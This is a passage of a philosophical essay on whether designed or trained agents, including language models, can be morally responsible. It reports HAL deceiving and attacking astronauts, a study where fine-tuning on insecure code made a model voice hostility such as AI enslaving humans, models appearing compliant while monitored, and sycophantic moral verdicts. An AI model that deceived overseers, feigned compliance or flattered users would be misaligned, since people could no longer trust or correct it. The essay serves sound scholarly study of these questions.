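Fischer and Ravizza do propose a positive condition, which is that an agent must take responsibility for the mechanism behind her actions. To do this, she has to see herself as someone whose choices affect the world and as a fair target for reactive attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. She must also base these beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way.

Children get this evidence from experience. A girl throws her brother's toy boat out of the window, it breaks, and he is furious with her. From many such incidents she learns that she can make things happen and that other people may be right to mind what she does. The condition resembles the developmental claim but requires less, because a girl who had only ever been helpful could learn the same things from being thanked.

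Mele asks why it should matter where these beliefs came from. The question arises for an instant agent who already sees herself in this way. Fischer and Ravizza would have to show that she is impossible or explain why her view of herself can't help make her morally responsible unless she formed it in response to her own past actions.

Mele also describes a man called Phil, who believes for philosophical reasons that nobody deserves praise or blame. Phil is a good neighbour and gives time and money to charity. One night, brain surgery gives him the belief that he can deserve praise after all. The next morning he spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends. Mele thinks it would be hard to convince most readers that Phil deserves no credit, even though his new belief about himself did not come from his experience.

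Fischer and Ravizza could say that the instant agent's beliefs are no better than a lucky guess. That would be a good reason to deny that she knows she is answerable to others, but not to excuse her if she pushes someone down the stairs. Her excuse would be that, although she rightly expected people to blame her, she hadn't yet learned to expect it.

Their other arguments for a historical condition don't show that a responsible agent needs a past either. One concerns a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian and is responsible because of what he did earlier that evening. His earlier conduct explains how he can be responsible for a death he could no longer prevent, but not why a sober agent would need a past. The other arguments rely on manipulation cases, which support only a negative condition, that the agent was not manipulated.

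### Frankfurt's view that only the present matters

Harry Frankfurt rejects negative conditions as well. On his view, a person is responsible for what she does if she acts on a desire that she wholeheartedly supports and that fits well enough with the rest of her mind. How she acquired the desire makes no difference. He points out that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and writes that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". He accepts that a manipulator could create a free agent.

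On this view, Beth is as responsible as Ann. McKenna calls this kind of answer a hard-line reply, because it accepts that the manipulated person is responsible. A soft-line reply looks for a difference between her and everyone else. In *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (2012), McKenna argued on Frankfurt's behalf that defenders of historical theories hadn't refuted this view. But he has never fully committed to it, and in *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility* (2016), he worked out a historical theory that captures what people find gripping about cases like Beth's.

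The hard-line reply is easier to accept when we think about what Beth can still do. If she were about to review the manuscript and heard that a friend was in hospital, she could see that this mattered more and leave, so she isn't in a trance. The philosopher Manuel Vargas considers a version in which the brainwashers make Beth evil for one day, and he thinks she is responsible for the evil she does that day.

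David Brink describes a case in which Fig's psychosis makes her believe Professor Plum is a threat to her, but she is too ill to act on the belief. Manipulators then make her able to respond to reasons, and she kills him. Brink thinks she is as responsible as any other killer. Mele could agree, because the manipulators didn't reverse any long-standing values that had kept Fig from killing people. So the case shows only that manipulation doesn't always excuse the person manipulated.

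Cyr takes a position in between. He thinks Beth is responsible for staying late, but less so than Ann, because the values she now acts on are largely a matter of luck. As she reflects on those values and adjusts them, they become less a matter of luck and she becomes more responsible.

He supports this with another of Mele's examples. Carl is on a diet, and a manipulator flashes a subliminal message that gives him a moderate urge to eat a snack. He usually resists such urges, but this time he gives in. Mele and Cyr agree that Carl is still responsible. In a series of similar cases, the influence could get slightly stronger each time, until it is as drastic as what happened to Beth. It would be odd if Carl went from fully responsible to not responsible at all between one case and the next. Cyr can say that Carl's responsibility gradually declines.

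Cyr's view keeps part of the developmental claim. A newly made being would already be a moral agent, but it would be only a little responsible for its first actions and could become more responsible by shaping its own character.

### Diana and Ernie

Mele's zygote argument is about someone who has both a designer and an ordinary childhood. In a universe where earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything that happens, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out which zygote would grow into a man who would bring it about, and creates it in a woman called Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, who thirty years later deliberates rationally, decides that a certain action is best and does it, as Diana planned.

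The argument then has two premises:

1. Ernie isn't responsible for his action, because of how Diana produced his zygote.
2. There is no significant difference between how his zygote came to exist and how any other zygote comes to exist in such a universe.

It follows that nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything. The usual target of this argument is compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if earlier causes settle everything they do. But it also raises a problem for the essayist. As a child, Ernie presumably grabbed toys, upset people, felt sorry and learned to do better, so he went through every stage in the essayist's sequence, even though Diana had settled the outcome before he was born. If he isn't responsible, going through the stages isn't enough to make someone responsible, and if he is, someone can have a designer and still be a moral agent.

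Fischer thinks that Ernie is responsible, although he thinks people brainwashed as adults are not. Gudmunsen explains that brainwashers override someone's existing values, whereas Ernie had none for Diana to override. So one of the best-known defenders of a historical condition accepts that a designed agent can be responsible.

Gudmunsen disagrees with him. He proposes that an agent doesn't act autonomously if the causal source of the action, roughly the cause most strongly and reliably connected with it, is something another agent did. On this view, Ernie isn't autonomous if Diana planned everything he does. Ordinary people are autonomous, because evolution and chance are not agents, and parents who conceive a child don't settle how she will behave.

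Mele imagines that a natural electrical field changes Beth's values, with no dean or brainwashers involved. Gudmunsen accepts that she would then still be autonomous. But she loses the same values as in the brainwashing case, just as suddenly, and has no more say in it. It is hard to see why she should deserve more credit for staying late when the change was caused by a field instead of a person. A manipulator's presence may seem to matter so much because it gives us someone else to blame.

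### Strawson's regress

If Diana's influence disqualifies Ernie, ordinary influences may disqualify the rest of us, as Strawson, in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues. One of his examples is a person on the way to buy a cake with a last ten-pound note, who meets someone collecting for Oxfam outside the shop. Suppose that a man in this position gives the money away. Strawson's argument would go like this:

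1. He gives the money because of the way he is, for instance because he is generous.
2. To be truly responsible for giving it, he must be truly responsible for being generous.
3. To be truly responsible for that, he must have chosen to become generous.
4. He must have made that choice for reasons, perhaps because he was ashamed of his selfishness. So he already had values on which he based it.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, he must be truly responsible for those earlier values, which requires a still earlier choice based on still earlier values.

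The series would have to go back forever, but the man's life had a beginning. Strawson concludes that nobody is truly responsible for anything. He adds that random events in the brain wouldn't help, because nobody is responsible for those either.

Living through varied responses doesn't stop the regress, because what people learn from them depends on preferences they never chose. On Strawson's argument, early experience is part of what pre-sets human beings, whereas the essayist thinks experience frees them from being pre-set.

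Strawson's standard can't help the essayist because it would disqualify people as well as androids, and there are good reasons to reject it. He explains true responsibility as the kind that would make it make sense to say that people deserve eternal torment in hell or eternal bliss in heaven. Without it, he thinks, no punishment is ultimately fair. According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, this means that punishing people for their actions would be no more just than punishing them for their hair colour. But as Nailer points out, a more limited kind of responsibility might justify a more limited punishment. A man who robs a shop may deserve a fine or a year in prison even though he did not create himself.

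In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman adds that some of our common-sense ideas about responsibility support the requirement of self-creation and others contradict it. For example, we feel sorry for a cruel man when we hear about his childhood, but we may still blame him.

### Kane's formative choices

Robert Kane tries to meet something like Strawson's demand. In *Libertarianism* (Kane, 2009), he argues that free will requires people to be the ultimate source of at least some of their own purposes. He thinks they become this source through self-forming actions, choices that nothing earlier determines.

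In Kane's best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to get to the meeting for the sake of her career. She is trying to do both, and it isn't settled which effort will succeed. Kane argues that she is responsible whichever she does, because either way she succeeds in something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Choices like this gradually form her character. Campbell (2017) explains in *Self-Forming Actions, Snap Decisions, and Indeterminism* that Kane allows that this freely formed character may determine some of her later actions.

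This is a serious attempt to show how a past could make someone responsible, and it supports a historical condition on actions that come from a settled character. But it faces a problem about luck. Suppose two businesswomen are identical in every respect up to the moment of choice, including how hard they are trying to help, but one stops and the other walks on. Nothing about them explains the difference, so it seems to be luck that one is now a slightly better person than the other.

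Kane can say that the woman is responsible for both of her motives because she endorsed them in earlier self-forming actions. *Can Self-Forming Actions Dispel Worries about Luck?* (2017) argues that this appeal to earlier actions is unsatisfactory. One difficulty is that her first self-forming action had none before it. If she could be responsible for that one anyway, a being could be responsible without having formed any of its motives. If she couldn't, that action can't help make her responsible for later ones.

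Kane's view also makes moral agency depend on whether certain events in the brain are undetermined, and nobody knows whether they are. The view wouldn't obviously favour people who developed over those who didn't. An instant agent who was torn between helping a stranger and catching a train might face a choice as open as the businesswoman's. It would have no formed character yet, but it could begin to form one with that choice.

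### History as evidence

Even if moral agency doesn't require a particular past, there are good reasons to ask about someone's history. A pilot who wants to fly passengers across the Atlantic has to show that she has flown many hours. She learned by flying those hours, and her logbook is evidence that she can fly. But having flown them isn't the same thing as being able to fly. If a passenger with no training took over from two unconscious pilots and landed safely in a storm, then repeated the landing fifty times in a simulator, we would have to admit that he could fly.

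If history is only evidence of moral agency, we wouldn't need to know a being's past if we knew enough about what it is like now. But if history is part of moral agency, as it is part of being a veteran, knowing what the being is like now could never be enough. So we can ask someone who doubts that an instant agent is a moral agent what would change her mind. If she would accept proof that it understands why cruelty is wrong and cares about the people it meets, she was treating its past only as evidence.

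The distinction may explain some of our reactions to these stories. By stipulation, the two agents are exactly alike, so we can't learn anything more from their pasts about what either of them can do. But we have spent our lives judging people partly by their records, and we may find it hard to stop. A reader may feel the same wariness about Athena as about the man who came out of the transformation machine, and mistake it for the judgement that she isn't responsible. This can't fully explain Beth's case, since people can be quite sure that her new values are genuine and still think something is wrong.

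A person's record is good evidence of whether he cares about someone only if it includes occasions on which a person who cared would have acted differently from one who didn't. Suppose a man has looked after his rich uncle devotedly for ten years, knowing that the will depends on it. His record is long, but it is weak evidence that he cares for his uncle, because a greedy man would have done the same. If he visited his uncle's widow to comfort her after learning that the will left him nothing, that one visit might be better evidence than the ten years of care.

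## Pre-set responses in machines

The essayist complains that the replicants' makers "pre-programmed" everything into them, and The Texas Orator's essay concludes much the same about real AI. But programmers can fix different things in advance. They can write every response, as the programmers of Block's conversation machine did, or write a rule from which the machine works out its responses. They can also write a learning procedure that changes the machine's rules, and choose the standard by which the procedure ranks responses. If they fix only the procedure and the standard, the machine may give responses that nobody wrote and that depend on its own experience.

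### Lovelace, Turing and HAL

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Many people have since made the same objection to computers in general.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection that machines can do only what we know how to order them to do, partly by saying that machines often surprised him. He admitted that this was largely because he worked out too hastily what they would do. A machine can behave unpredictably without choosing its behaviour, just as dice can land in a surprising way without choosing to.

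His better reply was that a machine could learn. He proposed writing a program to imitate a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. A teacher would reward and punish this "child machine", which would tend to repeat whatever had led to rewards. Turing thought the teacher would also have to give it instructions in some language, because rewards and punishments convey so little information. A boy who had to learn a poem by guessing its words, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before he knew it.

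Turing noticed that a learning machine seems paradoxical, because its rules are supposed to determine what it will do whatever happens to it, yet learning changes them. He answered that permanent rules can govern how temporary ones change, and compared the permanent rules to the Constitution of the United States, which stays in force while Congress passes and repeals ordinary laws. The programmers of a child machine would design it to learn without needing to know what it would learn.

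In 1996 the chess computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), Dennett thinks Deep Blue itself beat Kasparov. Its designers deserve credit for building it, but none of them could have beaten him.

As Hakli and Mäkelä report, Dennett thinks moral responsibility requires higher-order intentionality, which means having beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires. Being able to beat someone at chess isn't enough. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, seems to have higher-order intentionality. It reads the lips of two astronauts who are secretly discussing whether to disconnect it, and it hides what it has learned until it can attack them. Dennett thinks a computer with such abilities could in principle be guilty of murder.

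The Texas Orator essay draws a different lesson from HAL, that an AI can't reliably put human lives above a mission. In the essay's account, HAL had conflicting orders to pass on life-saving information and to keep the mission's objectives secret, and it chose secrecy. That choice is evidence of terrible priorities, but a moral agent can have terrible priorities. A human officer might make the same choice, and we would blame him for it.

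### Matchboxes that learn

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set out an influential test for agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). Formosa and colleagues list its three conditions as interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. An interactive system and its environment affect each other. An autonomous system, in this weak sense, can change its state without an outside prompt for each change. An adaptable system can also change the rules that govern those changes.

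Floridi and Sanders argue that whether a system is adaptable depends on the level of abstraction, roughly the set of features an observer tracks. One of their examples is a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the computer scientist Donald Michie made from about 300 matchboxes in the early 1960s. Each box stood for a position in the game and held coloured beads that stood for possible moves. Michie shook the box for the current position and played the move shown by the bead that came out. If the machine won, he added beads of the colours it had played, and if it lost, he took some away. Over many games, it came to play much better.

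The machine's chances of making each move are fixed during a single game but change over a whole tournament. They change according to fixed rules, because Michie specified exactly when to add and remove beads. He also set the standard, which was winning, but he didn't fix which opening move the machine would end up playing most often.

We can't disqualify a machine from moral agency just because its rules are fixed at some level of description. The laws that govern a girl's brain cells don't change when she learns to share, but we don't conclude that her generosity was pre-set.

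Adaptability doesn't bring a machine much closer to moral agency either. Floridi and Sanders count any agent that can do moral good or harm as a moral agent, whether or not it is responsible for what it does. A hospital program that learned to adjust patients' drug doses could meet this definition without understanding why overdoses matter. In the sense used here, a moral agent must be able to act for that kind of reason.

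### How a language model gets its responses

Older programs for moral questions often followed explicit rules. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, gives the example of MedEthEx, which applied four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. Users could trace each recommendation to the rules that produced it. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, instead learns patterns from enormous amounts of text, and there is no list of its rules that anyone can read.

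Training usually begins with prediction. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Suppose a passage begins "She found a wallet and returned it to its", and the next word is "owner". If the model gave "owner" a low probability, the training program adjusts the weights to make that word more likely after similar passages. The program repeats this across trillions of words.

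A model trained only in this way will continue text, including cruel or dishonest text. Developers therefore train it further, partly by having it produce several answers to the same question. They score the answers and adjust the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people, another model or an automatic check. Zhihong Shao and colleagues described one widely used method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

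Suppose a user has broken his flatmate's favourite bowl and asks what to tell her. The model produces four answers. The first and fourth advise him to own up, and the other two advise him to blame the cat. The scorer gives them 1, 0, 0 and 1. One step of the method then goes like this:

1. The mean score is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5.
2. Every score is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.
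3. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives normalised scores of +1, −1, −1 and +1.
4. The training program adjusts the weights to make the first and fourth answers likelier and the second and third less likely.

If the first answer alone had advised honesty, the scores would have been 1, 0, 0 and 0. The normalised scores would have been about +1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others, so training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rare. If all four answers had scored the same, none would have differed from the mean, and the model would have learned nothing from that step about which was better.

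This is variation and selection within one system's history. It resembles the trial and error of Dennett's Skinnerian creatures, and it is much closer to premise 3 than to the essayist's description of ready-made responses. The developers didn't write the model's honest answers, and the model gives them partly because of what happened to its earlier answers.

But the developers chose the standard. If the scorer had preferred blaming the cat, the scores would have been 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the same arithmetic would have made lying more likely. Children don't choose the standard they start with either, but a child who blames the cat may see her sister shouting at it and feel bad, which can teach her something her parents never mentioned. No flatmate hears the lie in the training step, so the model learns about the harm only if the harm affects the score or the earlier text has already taught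 the model about it.

The weights also usually stay fixed once the model is in use. If the model gives a man bad advice on Monday, that won't by itself change the advice a woman gets on Tuesday, though developers may use such mistakes to train a later version. Within a conversation, however, the model's responses can change with what the user tells it, even though its weights stay the same. If the user adds that the flatmate's late mother made the bowl, the model may advise him to take more care over the apology.

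Requiring a moral agent to learn during use seems too strict, judging by the device that kept the door shut after it had stopped learning. A man with amnesia who cannot form lasting new memories may still notice that he is standing on someone's foot, understand why that matters and move.

### Backpropagation and the brain

The Texas Orator's essayist also objects to the way machines learn. Language models and most other neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. The essayist contrasts this with prospective configuration, a theory of learning in the brain that Yuhang Song and colleagues proposed in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024).

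The essayist quotes an example about a bear that fishes for salmon and, when it sees the river, expects to hear water and smell fish. One day it smells the fish but can't hear the water, perhaps because it has injured an ear. Backpropagation would weaken the connections that led it to expect the sound, but some of those connections also led it to expect the smell, so next time it would expect the smell less too. In prospective configuration, the neurons' activity first settles into a pattern that fits what happened, and the connections then change to preserve that pattern. This lets the bear correct its expectation of the sound and still expect the smell.

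The essayist concludes that brains are more flexible than machines, and that moral agency depends on this flexibility because people have to weigh new information against what they already believe and value. Song and colleagues support the hypothesis of prospective configuration with computer simulations and show that it fits results from several learning experiments, but this doesn't establish that the brain generally learns this way. The simulations used artificial neural networks, so a machine can learn by prospective configuration too.

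Even if every brain learned this way and no machine did, it wouldn't follow that only creatures with brains could be moral agents. The bear in the essayist's example has a brain, but nobody blames it for stealing fish. A woman who learned slowly and often muddled old lessons when learning new ones would still be a moral agent.

The essayist is right that interference between lessons can matter morally. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of writing code with security flaws without telling the user. Although the training had nothing to do with ethics in general, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans.

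The researchers also tried a version in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally flawed, but this training didn't make the model hostile. The result is alarming for anyone who wants reliable machines, but it also counts against the idea that somebody set a model's responses one by one. Training on code affected the model's statements about people, and the effect depended on whether the code was meant to deceive.

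### Values that a robot cannot give up

Most arguments against robot responsibility are based on a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this reply by supposing that engineers have already built a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs, including consciousness and the ability to reflect critically on its values. They argue that this robot might still not be responsible, because responsibility also depends on how it acquired those capacities.

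The obvious objection is that genes and upbringing program people too. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that outside influences may determine what people are like, but they think some kinds of influence undermine autonomy and others don't. In their view, engineering a robot is closer to what the brainwashers did to Beth than to an ordinary childhood. They draw on Mele's idea of a compelled value, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

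1. If an agent can't give up a value and didn't arrange to be in that position, the value isn't authentically its own.
2. A robot must get at least one value from its engineers, such as a reward function, which is a formula for scoring outcomes. Without one it would have no motive to do anything, even to learn.
3. The robot can't give up that value.
4. The value is therefore not authentically the robot's own, and this undermines its responsibility for whatever it does because of that value.

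On this argument it makes no difference if the robot learns and surprises its designers, because the installed value guides what it learns.

Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with the son of a tyrannical soldier. The son takes on his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he starts to feel uncomfortable, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that we can even imagine this story about a robot.

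But the son must have had some reason to feel uncomfortable. Perhaps he couldn't bear to see people suffer, had been like that since he was small, and couldn't have changed it. By the first step of the argument, his horror at suffering wouldn't be authentically his own, and he would be less responsible for becoming a peace activist. That seems wrong. Hakli and Mäkelä can't reply that his feeling came from nature whereas the robot's values came from engineers, because they say compulsion doesn't have to come from an agent.

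The second step is also less convincing for language models than for the robots they had in mind. A robot may have a score that it tries to maximise as it moves around. In the training described above, the training program uses the score to adjust the model's weights, and after training the model may have no score to maximise. It keeps whatever tendencies the scores strengthened, and these may not be the ones its developers wanted. Brophy warns that a monitored model may learn to appear compliant without being so. Developers therefore can't simply install a value of their choice, though this doesn't mean that the model chose its tendencies.

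The third step may be true of current models, which can't normally retrain themselves. But if engineers built a robot that could examine and give up any of its values, like Mele's Athena, this argument wouldn't apply to it, even though the robot would still have been engineered.

Formosa and colleagues say that current AI systems resemble people who grew up under strongly oppressive socialisation, because training imposes the systems' "values" from outside and the systems can't critically revise them. This is a good reason to doubt that the systems are autonomous, but a weaker reason to deny that they are moral agents. A woman whose family taught her never to question her husband may have lost much of her autonomy, but she can still be kind or cruel to her neighbours, and responsible for how she treats them.

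People also go on shaping each other throughout their lives. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) argues that praise and blame work largely by conditioning, and that in this respect "we are programming one another". If a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to see the end of a match in a sports bar, the friend's resentment stings and makes him less likely to do it again. The sting isn't what made it wrong to break the promise. Gogoshin concludes that robots that reliably follow moral rules could be responsible enough to belong to the moral community.

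Gogoshin is right that conditioning can't disqualify robots without disqualifying a great many people. But her standard for responsibility requires only the right behaviour, so Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices for the sake of his profits, would meet it. She accepts that moral autonomy requires more. Her argument therefore supports treating some robots as responsible for practical purposes, but it doesn't show that they act for moral reasons.

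### Designers who decide what a machine believes

In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) compares machines with companies. Many philosophers think a company can be responsible for poisoning a river even if no single employee decided to do it. People create both companies and intelligent machines for their own purposes, so it may seem that machines could be responsible too.

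Courtenage argues that machines like today's can't be responsible agents. A responsible agent has to choose freely, but these machines choose on the basis of beliefs and desires that their designers determined in advance. He thinks this puts them in the same position as someone who has been secretly manipulated. The objection doesn't apply to companies, because they choose through their human members, who can choose freely.

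He opens with Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who looks after a sick girl. Klara comes to believe that a construction machine is causing the illness, and that she can destroy it only by giving up some of the fluid she needs to function. This example is a problem for his premise. Klara's makers may have given her a desire to look after children, but they can't have given her that belief about the machine, which she formed herself from what she saw. Designers of a machine that learns about the world decide how it will form beliefs, but most of the beliefs themselves usually depend on what it encounters.

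Courtenage allows for an exception he calls weak design, in which designers settle only abstract, high-level matters. Their influence might then be slight enough for the machine to be responsible. That is reasonable, but it is hard to say how slight the influence would have to be. An abstract instruction can also have more influence than a specific one. "Care about people" would affect nearly everything a machine did, while "Never open the left-hand drawer" would affect almost nothing.

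### Whether a designed agent could be autonomous

Gudmunsen holds that an agent isn't autonomous if another agent is the causal source of its actions. He thinks that by this standard no existing artificial system is autonomous, and neither is any that engineers make by ordinary machine learning. But he rejects the claim that design always rules out autonomy, because a designer could let something that isn't an agent be the causal source of the system's actions.

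A designer could write a list of desires and assign some of them to the machine at random. Gudmunsen thinks this wouldn't remove the designer's influence, since the designer would still have written the list. Generating the desires themselves at random might, but he suspects that the result wouldn't be a coherent agent.

A designer could also try to make a machine that decides for itself. Gudmunsen doubts that good intentions would help, because the designer would still have to choose the machine's parts and abilities, which would limit what it could do. He compares such a designer to Daedalus, who gave his son Icarus wings made with wax.

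Gudmunsen's preferred solution is evolution. Researchers in artificial life create populations of simple programs that vary, compete and reproduce in a simulated environment. If an artificial agent evolved this way with very little interference from its designers, its actions might be due mainly to evolutionary forces. Gudmunsen partly agrees with the essayist, who also treats natural selection as important. But Gudmunsen values evolution because no agent controls it, and he doesn't think a moral agent has to be conscious.

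He says that being unable to fly or breathe underwater undermines an agent's autonomy if the agent was designed, though not if it evolved. But being unable to fly doesn't stop anyone from deciding whether to keep a promise, and it is hard to see why this inability should matter more when an engineer caused it.

Designers are also probably not always the cause most reliably connected with what a trained machine does. Suppose a man tells a language model that he has chest pain, and it advises him to call an ambulance. It would have responded differently if he had described a stubbed toe. Its developers' decisions explain why it responds to symptoms at all, but his symptoms and the way the model processes them explain why it gave this advice. Similarly, medical school explains why a doctor knows what chest pain may mean, but we still say that she made the diagnosis.

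### Relying on other people's judgement

Gudmunsen also objects that many machines leave moral judgement to people. He imagines a Moral Decision Machine with a huge database of situations people have faced and what they did. Given a new situation, it finds one that is the same in every relevant respect and does what the person did. He argues that this machine responds to moral reasons as well as people do. But it treats each person's decision as final, much as Eleanor does when she accepts her friend's verdict about meat. He suggests that relying on others in this way undermines the machine's autonomy, and so its responsibility.

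The first part of this argument concedes too much to the machine. No two situations are exactly alike, so something has to determine which differences matter. A woman who has promised to meet a friend for lunch has a good excuse for breaking the promise if her son is ill, but not if she has found a better restaurant. To tell these cases apart, the machine has to register that a sick child matters more than better food. If its programmers worked this out for every case, the machine resembles Block's. If it can work this out for itself, it is doing some of its own moral thinking and isn't relying completely on the people in its database.

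Gudmunsen thinks that systems trained on human feedback also defer to people, and that language models may too, though he calls them a borderline case. He mistakenly describes language models as searching large databases for matches. A language model doesn't look through its training text when it answers a question, unless someone has connected it to a search tool. Training on that text changed its weights, somewhat as years of reading change a person.

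Learning from other people's judgements is different from continuing to depend on them. A trainee judge may begin by copying experienced colleagues and later be able to explain where one of them went wrong. Whether a language model has reached that stage depends on how it handles cases its training didn't prepare it for.

### Whether current models respond to moral reasons

Language models can give moral advice that people like. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with answers that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had given in his newspaper column, *The Ethicist*. On average, people rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's.

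But good advice may come from imitating good advice. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving suitable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. They call the difficulty of telling these apart the facsimile problem, and they recommend testing models on cases that are unlikely to appear in the training text. For example, a man might donate sperm so that his infertile son and the son's wife can have a child. This looks a bit like incest, but the usual objections to incest don't apply, so a model that raised them would be reacting to a superficial resemblance.

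Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, claims that language models respond to reasons and even have a functional kind of free will. Porter's experiment gave a model moral dilemmas, then introduced new factors, such as a personal relationship or social pressure, to see whether it would adjust its decisions. But adjusting isn't enough to show that a model responds to reasons, since some new factors ought to make no difference. A juror who changes her verdict to guilty because the others are glaring at her is responding to social pressure, not to a reason for thinking the defendant guilty.

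Other researchers have tested whether models change their answers when they shouldn't. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they studied tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas however the question was worded. Such a model may say no when asked whether to report a colleague, and no again when asked whether to keep quiet about him. The people in the study didn't show this bias. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues gave models the same moral conflicts from each side's point of view. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they weren't in the wrong.

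People are inconsistent too, and a friend who has heard only your side of a quarrel will often agree with you. But these failures are a problem for the claim that the models were regularly receptive to moral reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza require, because the wording of a question and the identity of the person asking shouldn't decide who was at fault. Both studies tested models that have since been replaced, so their percentages may not apply to today's systems.

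We can't settle the matter by asking a model for its reasons. As Brophy points out, a model's explanation may be a plausible story that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. People sometimes invent explanations too. A more informative test is to change the supposed reason and see whether the answer changes, then change irrelevant details and see whether it stays the same.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) concludes that AI systems had only a minimal level of the moral competence that moral agency requires. She argues that they lacked moral understanding and weren't responsive to moral reasons, and that they couldn't act intentionally because they had no mental states. She completed the thesis in January 2025, so it doesn't cover later systems. Her objection is to what the systems she assessed could do, and she thinks an AI could in principle be a moral agent. If she is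 right, better engineering might produce one, whereas Hakli and Mäkelä think the engineering is itself the problem.

### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, published a document called Claude's constitution. It describes the character and values that Anthropic hopes its models will have, and the company uses it in training them. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. But Anthropic says it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and it explains its reasons in the hope that Claude will agree with them.

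In the document, Anthropic hopes that values that come from training can be a model's own, and remarks that "everyone's character comes from somewhere". It hopes that Claude can at least have the kind of freedom that consists in thinking and acting coherently, rationally and in ways that express a character Claude endorses. This is close to Frankfurt's view that what matters is what we are like, not how we became that way.

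The remark about character is true but doesn't show much, because Beth's new character came from somewhere too. A model that has learned to approve of its values may be in her position, since the same training produced both the values and the approval. Anthropic acknowledges that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so the company says it doesn't treat this endorsement as strong evidence that it has got things right.

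The constitution also asks Claude, for now, not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI, even if its own ethical reasoning leads it to think it should. Claude may object or refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie or sabotage the work to get its way. Anthropic's reason is that training is unreliable, so a model might have bad values without knowing it.

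Gudmunsen might say that this makes the model less autonomous. But deferring can be a sensible response to one's own faults. The manager, for example, asks a colleague to decide about the promotion because he knows he favours his nephew. A model would be exercising moral judgement if it accepted correction for a similar reason, but not if it did so only because training had made that likely.

Both models might quote the constitution's argument word for word, so we can't tell which kind a model is from its agreement with the document. Disagreement might be more informative. If a model found a real mistake in the constitution, explained it with an argument nobody had trained it to give, and would drop the objection if someone showed that the argument failed, it would be hard to say that the model was only repeating the standard its trainers had chosen.
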